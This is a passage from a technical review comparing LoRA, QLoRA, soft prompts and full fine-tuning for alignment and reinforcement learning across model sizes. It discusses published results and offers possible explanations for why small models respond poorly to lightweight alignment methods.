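Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is more demanding than training a model to refuse, which has a simple target response, because the model has to find responses that a reward model scores highly. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, called XXS, XS and S. The paper does not give their parameter counts. LoRA changed only the attention matrices. Every model trained on a given task used the same reward model, so differences in reward quality could not affect the comparison.

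A larger PaLM 2 model judged the results. For harmlessness, it decided whether each response was harmless. For summaries, it compared each one with a summary by an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 S. The recovery fractions below are a calculation from the paper's scores, with the model after supervised training as the starting point and LoRA at rank 16 throughout:

| Task | Model | Before RLHF | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Gap | Recovery |
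|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses | XXS | 66.7 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 0.0 | 100% |
| | XS | 70.3 | 96.1 | 97.4 | −1.3 | 105% |
| | S | 75.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.2 | 99% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | XXS | 16.0 | 48.4 | 31.7 | 16.7 | 48% |
| | XS | 33.6 | 77.7 | 79.5 | −1.8 | 104% |
| | S | 50.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Summaries of chats | XXS | 14.1 | 33.7 | 31.7 | 2.0 | 90% |
| | XS | 48.1 | 64.3 | 65.5 | −1.2 | 107% |
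| | S | 50.0 | 73.2 | 75.5 | −2.3 | 110% |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning on harmlessness even on XXS, the smallest model. On Reddit summaries, it achieved only half of full fine-tuning's improvement on XXS but essentially all of it on the two larger models. A ceiling on scores cannot explain why the gap closed on the larger models, because full fine-tuning improved their scores more than it improved the smallest model's. This is evidence that base model size can matter for preference training, but it comes from one task and one pair of scores. On chat summaries, LoRA fell only slightly short of full fine-tuning on XXS.

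Helpfulness shows no such trend. Full fine-tuning and LoRA won 5.9% and 5.6% of comparisons on XXS, 53.5% and 52.5% on XS, and 63.0% and 61.3% on S. The gap between the two methods grows slightly with size, though both win so rarely on XXS that there is little room for a gap there.

The harmlessness test could hide a difference between the two methods. Both score about 96% at every size, which leaves little room for one to beat the other. Responses are also scored only as harmful or not, so an unhelpful refusal gets full marks, and the models with the best scores were not necessarily the most helpful. On the S model, LoRA with rank 1 had the highest harmlessness score (98.2%) and the lowest helpfulness score (57.9%). The paper's headline comparison uses the best of four ranks for each task, which slightly favours LoRA.

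Sidahmed and colleagues also trained reward models with both methods and concluded that LoRA becomes more effective as the base model grows, but their results support this only on some tasks. They measured accuracy as how often a reward model ranks the preferred response higher. On harmlessness, LoRA with rank 8 trails by 0.9 points on XXS and 0.2 on XS, then leads by 2.5 on S. On helpfulness at the same rank, it trails by 0.9 points on XXS, leads by 0.6 on XS, and trails by 1.6 on S. Changing the rank on the S model moved its harmlessness accuracy by as much as 4.1 points, more than any of these gaps, so the apparent trend could be noise.

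### A 7B model with a borrowed baseline

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, ran RLHF on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA using rank-8 LoRA and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Other language models judged the model's answers to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 37.0% after supervised training, 46.7% after full fine-tuning with PPO and 47.5% after LoRA with PPO.

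The full fine-tuning result comes from a published checkpoint because the researchers lacked the hardware to train their own. That checkpoint was trained for the equivalent of 40 steps in their set-up, while the LoRA model was trained for 100. The comparison still shows that LoRA can produce an improvement of the expected size at 7B, but it is not precise enough to show which method is better.

The study also shows that one setting can create a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues set LoRA's scaling constant α to 64. With α at 1, the default in the code they used, the win rate fell by about 6 points. LoRA would then have trailed full fine-tuning by about 5 points and achieved less than half of full fine-tuning's improvement.

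This experiment also gives some evidence on honesty, which the refusal and harmlessness tests do not measure. Sun and colleagues report that PPO made the model's answers less factual, and that training with LoRA largely avoided this. They also found that LoRA did not need the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, reaching a win rate of 48.2% without it. They suspect that LoRA limits drift because it leaves most of the weights unchanged. They could not test whether full fine-tuning would have got worse without the penalty.

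### Open-ended instruction following

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) covers the widest range of disclosed sizes. It compares full fine-tuning with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision, on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models were trained on a broad mixture of instructions and responses. QLoRA performed worse on average, but the gap shrank as the models grew, and the paper suggests that QLoRA may match full fine-tuning at still larger sizes.

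That average combines very different tests, including general knowledge, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and AlpacaEval, which measures win rates on open-ended requests. QLoRA came much closer to full fine-tuning on MMLU than on the average, but it consistently trailed on AlpacaEval. The researchers think this is because the task is open-ended. AlpacaEval is the closest of these tests to what users want from an aligned model, and a shrinking gap in the average does not show that the gap on AlpacaEval shrank.

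A smaller gap on large models may also mean that they had less to gain. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an earlier study with the first LLaMA models, found that instruction tuning brought the largest relative improvements to the smallest models. On MMLU and two other tests, the 65-billion-parameter model did at least as well without instruction tuning as with it.

Biderman and colleagues found no clear gap in a small test of ordinary LoRA on Llama-2-7B, using a version of the same data. The two studies also differ in the precision of the frozen weights, so it is unclear whether QLoRA's shortfall comes from low-rank training, the lower precision, or settings that suited one method better than the other.

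### Prompts trained for alignment

LoRA changes a model's weights, so its success is weak evidence about methods that only add vectors. *Aligner* (2023) tests an extreme case of such a method on LLaMA-7B. It trains as little as one "global" token, a vector shared across the model's layers, which makes it closer to a deep prompt than to an ordinary soft prompt. According to the paper's subtitle, this token is "worth millions of parameters" for alignment. The experiments cover instruction following, human preferences about safety, and reasoning.

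On LLaMA-7B, one such vector has 4,096 numbers, the width of the model. It could store fewer than 800 bits at the 0.19 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for soft prompts. That rate is only a rough guide because it comes from a tiny model and a different kind of prompt. Still, no plausible rate would let one vector memorise thousands of demonstrations. If one token can make a model follow instructions well, the training must mostly elicit abilities the model already has.

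The comparisons are mainly with LoRA, and both methods win in some examples and lose in others. Matching LoRA does not show that a method matches full fine-tuning, especially on open-ended requests, where QLoRA trailed. Success at 7 billion parameters also does not show what a soft prompt can do on a model with a few hundred million, the size at which soft prompts did worst on classification.

### Classifying unsafe prompts at 400 million parameters

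At that smaller size, the nearest evidence comes from the safety classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. These classifiers only need to recognise harmful requests, so training that works for them may still fail to teach a generative model to write suitable replies.

With tuned learning rates, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the encoder, but only on prompts from the same source as the training data. The researchers also tested their original models, trained at preset learning rates, on other collections of prompts. On WildJailbreak, where guessing scores 50%, the encoder scored 63.8% with LoRA and 69.6% with full fine-tuning. This 5.8-point gap was larger than the 2.1-point gap on prompts from the training source. LoRA also wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 27.1% for full fine-tuning.

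In earlier experiments on translation and question answering, by contrast, lightweight methods did better on unfamiliar data. The preset learning rate may explain the difference. On the validation data, the encoder's accuracy with LoRA ranged from 86.9% at a well-chosen rate to 68.0% at the highest rate tested, while its accuracy with full fine-tuning never fell below 83.2%. Alderete and colleagues do not report how the tuned encoders did on unfamiliar prompts.

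An 8-billion-parameter model given written instructions but no safety-classification training did worse than the best 400M classifiers on familiar prompts but much better on WildJailbreak, where it scored 73% to 78%. It wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of the harmless prompts. The 400M models were far behind on WildJailbreak and the harmless prompts whether they were trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning, so the training method mattered less than the difference between the base models. Size may not be the only reason for the gap, because the 8B model had already learned to follow instructions and the 400M models had not.

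### Which sizes and methods the studies cover

The studies are unevenly spread across model sizes:

| Base model size | LoRA, refusal and harmlessness | LoRA, preferences and rewards | LoRA, instruction following | Soft or deep prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Classifier only: Alderete and colleagues | – | – | – |
| 1 to 3 billion | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | – | – | – |
| 7 to 8 billion | Xue and Mirzasoleiman; Mou and colleagues | Mou and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | *Camels in a Changing Climate*; Biderman and colleagues | *Aligner* |
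| 13 to 14 billion | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | – | *Camels in a Changing Climate* | – |
| 70 billion | – | – | *Camels in a Changing Climate* | – |
| Undisclosed, three sizes | Sidahmed and colleagues | Sidahmed and colleagues | – | – |

A dash means that none of these studies covers the combination, though other studies may. Of the models in the table that write responses and whose size is known, only one has fewer than 7 billion parameters. This is a serious limitation because, on classification, the large differences between soft prompts and full fine-tuning appeared mostly below that size. The studies that compare several sizes within one family leave other uncertainties, because Sidahmed and colleagues do not disclose their model sizes and *Camels in a Changing Climate* changes the precision of the weights along with the training method.

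Some research on model size uses LoRA for every model, so it doesn't compare tuning methods. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a budget of training examples between demonstrations and a later stage of preference or reward training. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness, using LoRA because they needed so many runs. Larger models generally scored close to their best across a wider range of divisions.

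The researchers note that part of the difference between small and large models may be arithmetic, because they allow a fixed percentage loss, which is more points for a model with a higher best score. LoRA could also contribute. If it recovers less of full fine-tuning's improvement on small models, as in the Reddit summaries, or does worse with preferences than with demonstrations, as in Mou and colleagues' results for Qwen, then its best division may differ from that of full fine-tuning, and the difference between model sizes would partly reflect the training method. The experiment cannot separate these effects because it includes no fully fine-tuned models.

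## Why small models respond poorly to lightweight alignment

Small models did much worse than large ones with soft prompts on classification, with LoRA on one summarisation task, and with TinyLoRA, where the small model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. But LoRA made the smallest PaLM 2 model as harmless as full fine-tuning did, so small models do not always respond poorly. Several recent studies also got good results training models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with LoRA, though on mathematics rather than alignment.

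### Small models that LoRA improved

*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Other groups had already improved this model by reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning, and had published their data and rewards. *Tina* repeated five of these set-ups with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, then tested all the models with the same software. The starting model averaged 41.2 on six tests of mathematics and science, and 48.2 on the three largest.

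| Set-up | Full fine-tuning, six tests | LoRA, six tests | Full fine-tuning, three largest | LoRA, three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 48.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 48.7 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 44.5 | 48.6 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 41.6 | 50.6 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 51.4 |

LoRA beats full fine-tuning by 3.9 points on average over six tests, but by only 1.0 over the three largest. The other three have only 30 or 40 problems each. Wang and colleagues also scored several checkpoints from each LoRA run and reported the best, while each fully fine-tuned model had one released version. The results are good evidence that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on a small model, but weak evidence that it does better.

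DeepSeek had already trained this small model to write out long solutions, so it was unusually well prepared. The Tina paper suggests that LoRA may have mainly adapted the format of the model's reasoning without changing its knowledge. In the paper's training runs, the best checkpoint came around the point where the format reward and response length became unstable, while accuracy on the training problems had no such turning point.

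Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, included less prepared models. They trained five with LoRA and GRPO for up to 24 hours on a single graphics card, at ranks 8, 64 and 256. The scores below are for single attempts at competition problems, and the last column gives the direction of change on MATH-500 at rank 256:

| Model | AIME24, before | AIME24, after | AMC23, before | AMC23, after | MATH-500 |
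|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 28.9 | 40.0 | 58.8 | 79.2 | Up |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2.5 | 2.5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | Up |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | Up |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 22.2 | 18.9 | Down |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.4 | 8.5 | 46.9 | 48.3 | Down |

Only DeepScaleR, which had already been through reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning, improved clearly on the competition problems. Even that gain is uncertain, because the Tina researchers scored the same model at 36.7 on AIME24 and 77.5 on AMC23 without further training, close to its scores here after LoRA. Khan and colleagues limited responses to 3,584 tokens during training, so the model may mainly have learned to finish sooner.

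The unchanged scores are also suspicious. The paper reports nine before-and-after pairs of scores each for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the scores in each pair differ by at most 0.1 points. Random sampling alone would normally cause larger differences, so the final tests may have run without the adapters. The study has no full fine-tuning baseline because the graphics card didn't have enough memory.

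In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Rank-16 LoRA reached a reward just below 4.0, with or without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Full fine-tuning reached 3.0 with the penalty, but its reward fell to zero without it. However, the comparison used one random seed, 300 training steps and fixed settings, and a learning rate that suits LoRA is probably too high for full fine-tuning.

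"Responding poorly" can mean that a small model scores badly after any kind of training, or that a lightweight method recovers little of what full fine-tuning achieves. Some of the five explanations below account for low scores but predict no gap between lightweight methods and full fine-tuning.

### The model lacks the behaviour

A small model may have learned few of the behaviours that alignment training is meant to bring out. This idea builds on the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If a small model never learned the desired behaviour in pretraining, a larger adapter should not help, and even full fine-tuning on a modest dataset should do little. Good answers should also be rare even when the model is sampled many times.

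The best-known support for the hypothesis comes from larger models. *LIMA* (2023), which introduced it, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, and people often preferred its answers to those of models with far more alignment training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used no training at all. Its method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and as few as three example answers before the user's request. With strong base models such as Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, URIAL did better than alignment training. Since no weights change, the behaviour must come from what the model already knows and the text it is given. These results do not show that a 1-billion-parameter model has the same behaviour to bring out.

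Even at 65 billion parameters, the *LIMA* model was weak on harmlessness. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis object that many abilities keep improving as fine-tuning data grows. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance followed a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, across several sizes of Llama and Mistral models. They also found that suitable training made models better at using new knowledge, and call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

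*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment by changing only a model's final linear layer. On models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, this was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but not for school mathematics or truthful answers. A small model might therefore have what it needs to be harmless but not to be honest.

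Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis measurable. For a model with weights θ, they define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

P is a computer program whose length includes any prompt, compressed training examples or adapter weights it contains. Under the hypothesis, many difficult tasks need only a short program if it can use a pretrained model. No method can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers tried prompts, small training sets, LoRA and full fine-tuning, and kept the shortest program that reached each score.

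Some of these programs were very short. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte. Without adaptation, none of the pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%.

Instruction following is closer to alignment. The researchers measured it with IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit requirements. All three of their models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits. The best score was 49.6% for the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and 68.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The smaller model did not need a longer program, but it scored much lower even though the methods tried included full fine-tuning. This would be expected if the smaller model lacked some of the required behaviour, although the two models also had different pretraining.

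Repeated attempts test this more directly. On AMC23, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 24.2% of problems in a single attempt and 65.0% in at least one of 16. Khan and colleagues treat a gap this wide as a sign that the model has some ability that reinforcement learning can build on. On AIME24, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved only 13.3% of problems with 16 attempts, so a lack of ability is a more plausible explanation there.

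### The lightweight method cannot reach it

A small model may already have the behaviour, but in a form that the lightweight method cannot bring out. If so, full fine-tuning on the same data should succeed, a deep prompt or LoRA should do better than a soft prompt, and training more parameters may help.

Soft prompts often perform poorly on small models. RoBERTa-large, for example, failed on BoolQ with a soft prompt but nearly matched full fine-tuning with a deep prompt. This comparison doesn't explain why soft prompts work on larger models.

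For LoRA, the evidence is mixed. On GSM8K, the pretrained SmolLM3's score kept rising until the program used to adapt it reached 50 billion bits, about the size of all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. The larger Olmo 3 needed only 5 million bits to reach its best score. Full fine-tuning apparently improved the small model beyond what shorter programs achieved, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say by how much, and an undiscovered shorter program could do as well.

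Tina provides evidence against this explanation. On one dataset, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model at five ranks:

| Rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 47.7 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 47.0 |

If small models responded poorly because too few parameters were trained, rank 64 would work better than rank 4. Khan and colleagues found that rank 256 earned higher rewards than rank 8 on three of their five models. However, their runs were short, and a higher rank can make a model learn faster at a given learning rate, so the higher rewards may come from faster learning.

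### Training is unstable or badly tuned

The method may be able to make the change but have poor settings. If so, better settings should close the gap without extra parameters, and results should vary a lot between settings or random seeds.

LoRA's scaling constant α is one setting that researchers often leave at a default value. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) tested it on models from 184 million to 12 billion parameters. If one training step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB, the weight matrix changes by

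ΔW = (α/r)(BΔA + ΔBA) + (α/r)ΔBΔA

The first term, called the signal, points in a direction that reduces the loss. The second, the drift, arises because both matrices change at once, and may point in any direction. With common optimisers, each entry of A and B changes by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, so the signal is proportional to αη and the drift to αη². Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the signal but quadruples the drift, while doubling α doubles both.

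This suggests using a large α with a low learning rate. In the experiments, the best α was about 256√r. At rank 16 that gives α = 1,024, which multiplies the product BA by 64 before it is added to the weights, compared with 1 under the common default of α = r.

The table compares average scores for the default α, the recommended α, and the best settings found by searching over the learning rate or α. The 184-million-parameter model is DeBERTa-v3-base, tested on GLUE. The 7-billion-parameter model is Llama-2-7B, tested on mathematics, programming and common sense.

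| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, default α | LoRA, recommended α | Best learning rate | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184M, rank 8 | 86.7 | 81.9 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| 7B, rank 16 | 44.6 | 29.4 | 35.8 | 40.2 | 41.5 |
| 7B, rank 128 | 44.6 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 44.9 |

On the small model, a poor choice of LoRA's scaling factor, α, accounts for the whole gap with full fine-tuning. The clearest case is RTE, where LoRA scored 50.2 with the default α, about the same as guessing, and 80.9 with the recommended α, compared with 83.8 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's lead in the GLUE average is weaker evidence because the full fine-tuning score comes from an earlier paper and had no matching hyperparameter search.

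Yet poor scaling hurt the 7-billion-parameter model even more. Its gap at rank 16 was 15.2 points with the default α, compared with 4.8 on the small model. The tasks differ, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that bad tuning mainly harms small models. Bad tuning can explain a poor result at any size, but it can explain a trend with size only if the same settings suit large models better.

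Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, offer a reason why settings might not carry over between model sizes. They predict that LoRA's best learning rate is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the model's width, given the usual starting values (A random, B zero) and an update divided by the rank. For full fine-tuning, the best rate is proportional to 1/n.

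Suppose a researcher tunes the learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning at width 1,024 and reuses them at width 4,096. According to the theory, LoRA's rate is now twice what it should be and full fine-tuning's is four times. If the excess hurts full fine-tuning more, the gap between the methods shrinks on the larger model for reasons unrelated to what LoRA can learn. Zhang and colleagues' scaling study reused its rates in this way, so it could have this bias. However, Thinking Machines Lab found a constant ratio between the two methods' best rates, which counts against the theory's prediction. The theory also uses a much simplified setup with a single LoRA layer, one training example and a basic optimiser.

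The best learning rate can also depend on the rank. On Llama-3.2-1B, dividing the update by the rank kept the best learning rate about the same at every rank, but a slightly higher rate made training diverge. Without the division, the best rate fell as the rank rose, in theory in proportion to 1/√r. Khan and colleagues' published formula doesn't divide by the rank. If their code matched it, going from rank 8 to rank 256 would require a rate about 5.7 times lower. Keeping the same rate could explain why Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got worse at rank 256 while lower ranks mostly left them unchanged.

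### The model had too little pretraining

Small models may respond poorly to lightweight alignment because of what they learned in pretraining, not because they have few parameters. If so, a small model with more or better pretraining should respond well, and a large one with little pretraining should not.

Size is not enough by itself. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval under any adaptation method. After pretraining, its best scores were 67.6% and 68.5%. The intrinsic dimension of RoBERTa-Base also fell during pretraining, while its parameter count stayed the same.

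SmolLM3 gives a more useful comparison, because its developers also released a version with further training after pretraining:

| SmolLM3 version | GSM8K, best score | IFEval, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 58.4% | 49.6% |
| Post-trained | 82.8% | 70.5% |

After post-training, SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, did better on both tests than the pretrained Olmo 3 with 7 billion. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits added little once it had this training. A model that responds poorly to a small adapter may respond well after more training of all its weights, which also fits Tina's success with a distilled model. The comparison somewhat favors the post-trained version, because its training included the training data for both tests.

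More pretraining does not guarantee a better response to a lightweight method. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 60,000 tokens per parameter for Qwen3-0.6B. Before any LoRA training, Qwen3-0.6B scored 46.9 on AMC23. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has more than twice as many parameters but had about half as much pretraining data, scored 24.2. LoRA training then added almost nothing to Qwen3-0.6B's score. Alibaba had also trained Qwen3-0.6B to reason after pretraining, so it may have had little left to gain from a short LoRA run.

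With soft prompts, better pretraining can widen the gap, as in the BoolQ results for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The kind of pretraining matters too, since soft prompts often failed on mid-sized T5 models that had not been trained to continue ordinary text.

### The model has no room for the new behaviour

A small model may learn the new behaviour only by losing old abilities. If so, full fine-tuning should succeed on the alignment test but lower other scores, and smaller models should lose more. Raising the LoRA rank should also increase these losses. LoRA might then look better than full fine-tuning on a small model because it changes the model less.

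LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and other abilities in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's 1.5-billion-parameter model. That result fits part of this explanation, but it comes from only one model.

Lack of storage is an unlikely cause. Tan and colleagues measured a capacity of nearly 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with half a billion parameters could store about 2 billion bits, 100 times the earlier estimate for 50,000 demonstrations. Long pretraining may already have used most of this capacity, but an adapter adds new parameters. Old and new behaviours can still interfere with each other, because the adapter changes hidden states that the old abilities rely on.

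Rottman and colleagues' results on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 show how much drift LoRA allows. A higher rank let the model move further from its starting point, in line with an upper bound they derived for a one-layer network. Even so, rank-16 LoRA drifted less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning. The scores below come from training on GSM8K without a drift penalty:

| Rank | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) |
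|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 33.8 | 29.3 |
| 16 | 49.1 | 31.2 | 24.8 |
| 64 | 51.0 | 31.2 | 24.2 |
| 128 | 52.3 | 32.6 | 27.3 |

The GSM8K score improves steadily with rank, while the other two scores dip and partly recover. A real trade-off would probably make them worst at rank 128. GPQA has only 198 questions and the study used one seed, so noise could hide a small loss. Training on school mathematics may also interfere less with a model's other abilities than refusal training does.

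None of these studies measures forgetting at several sizes within one model family, so the idea that small models run out of capacity has less support than the other explanations.

### A diagnostic table

Each explanation predicts a different response to a few changes in training:

| Explanation | Full fine-tuning, same model and data | More trained parameters | Deep prompt or LoRA in place of a soft prompt | Better tuning | Extra check |
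|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is missing | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Good answers are rare in many attempts |
| Method cannot reach it | Succeeds | Often helps | Helps | Little gain | Good answers appear in some attempts |
| Training is badly tuned | Succeeds, if well tuned itself | Unpredictable | May help | Closes the gap | Results vary with seed or settings |
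| Too little pretraining | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | A same-sized model with more pretraining succeeds |
| No room | Succeeds, but other abilities fall | More is lost | May help | May reduce the loss | A larger model keeps its abilities |

The first four tests cannot distinguish a missing behaviour from too little pretraining, because too little pretraining is one reason a behaviour may be missing. Only a comparison between models of the same size can separate the two. Full fine-tuning should come first, with its own learning-rate search, because without it a developer cannot tell whether the adapter is weak or the model would have failed anyway. For alignment, the tests of other abilities should include harmless requests.

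More than one explanation can apply to the same model. Full fine-tuning on a large dataset can also teach a model a behaviour it lacks, while a small adapter does worse. The table is therefore most reliable when the dataset is small enough for the adapter to store.

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* gives an example from reinforcement learning. It uses the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as Tina, trains it on mathematics with GRPO, and tests it on AIME24. The LoRA rank was 64 in all runs.

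| Training | AIME24 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 29.8 | 100% |
| LoRA, default settings | 22.3 | 10% |
| LoRA, 10 times the learning rate | 22.3 | 10% |
| LoRA, recommended α | 32.3 | 131% |

LoRA's initial failure to improve this small model seems to come from bad tuning. Full fine-tuning on the same data gains more than eight points, so the model can learn the behaviour, and neither missing behaviour nor too little pretraining is the main problem. Raising the learning rate does not help, but changing α closes the gap with full fine-tuning without adding trained parameters. A developer who tried only the learning rate might rule out bad tuning and try a higher rank. A deep prompt would add little to the diagnosis, since LoRA already acts inside the layers.

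The example doesn't show whether the model lost other abilities, because all the tests were mathematical. The numbers may also be unreliable, because AIME24 has only 30 problems and other entries in the same set of results look wrong. For example, the results list the untrained model at 31.3% on MATH-500, but the Tina researchers measured 82.6%.
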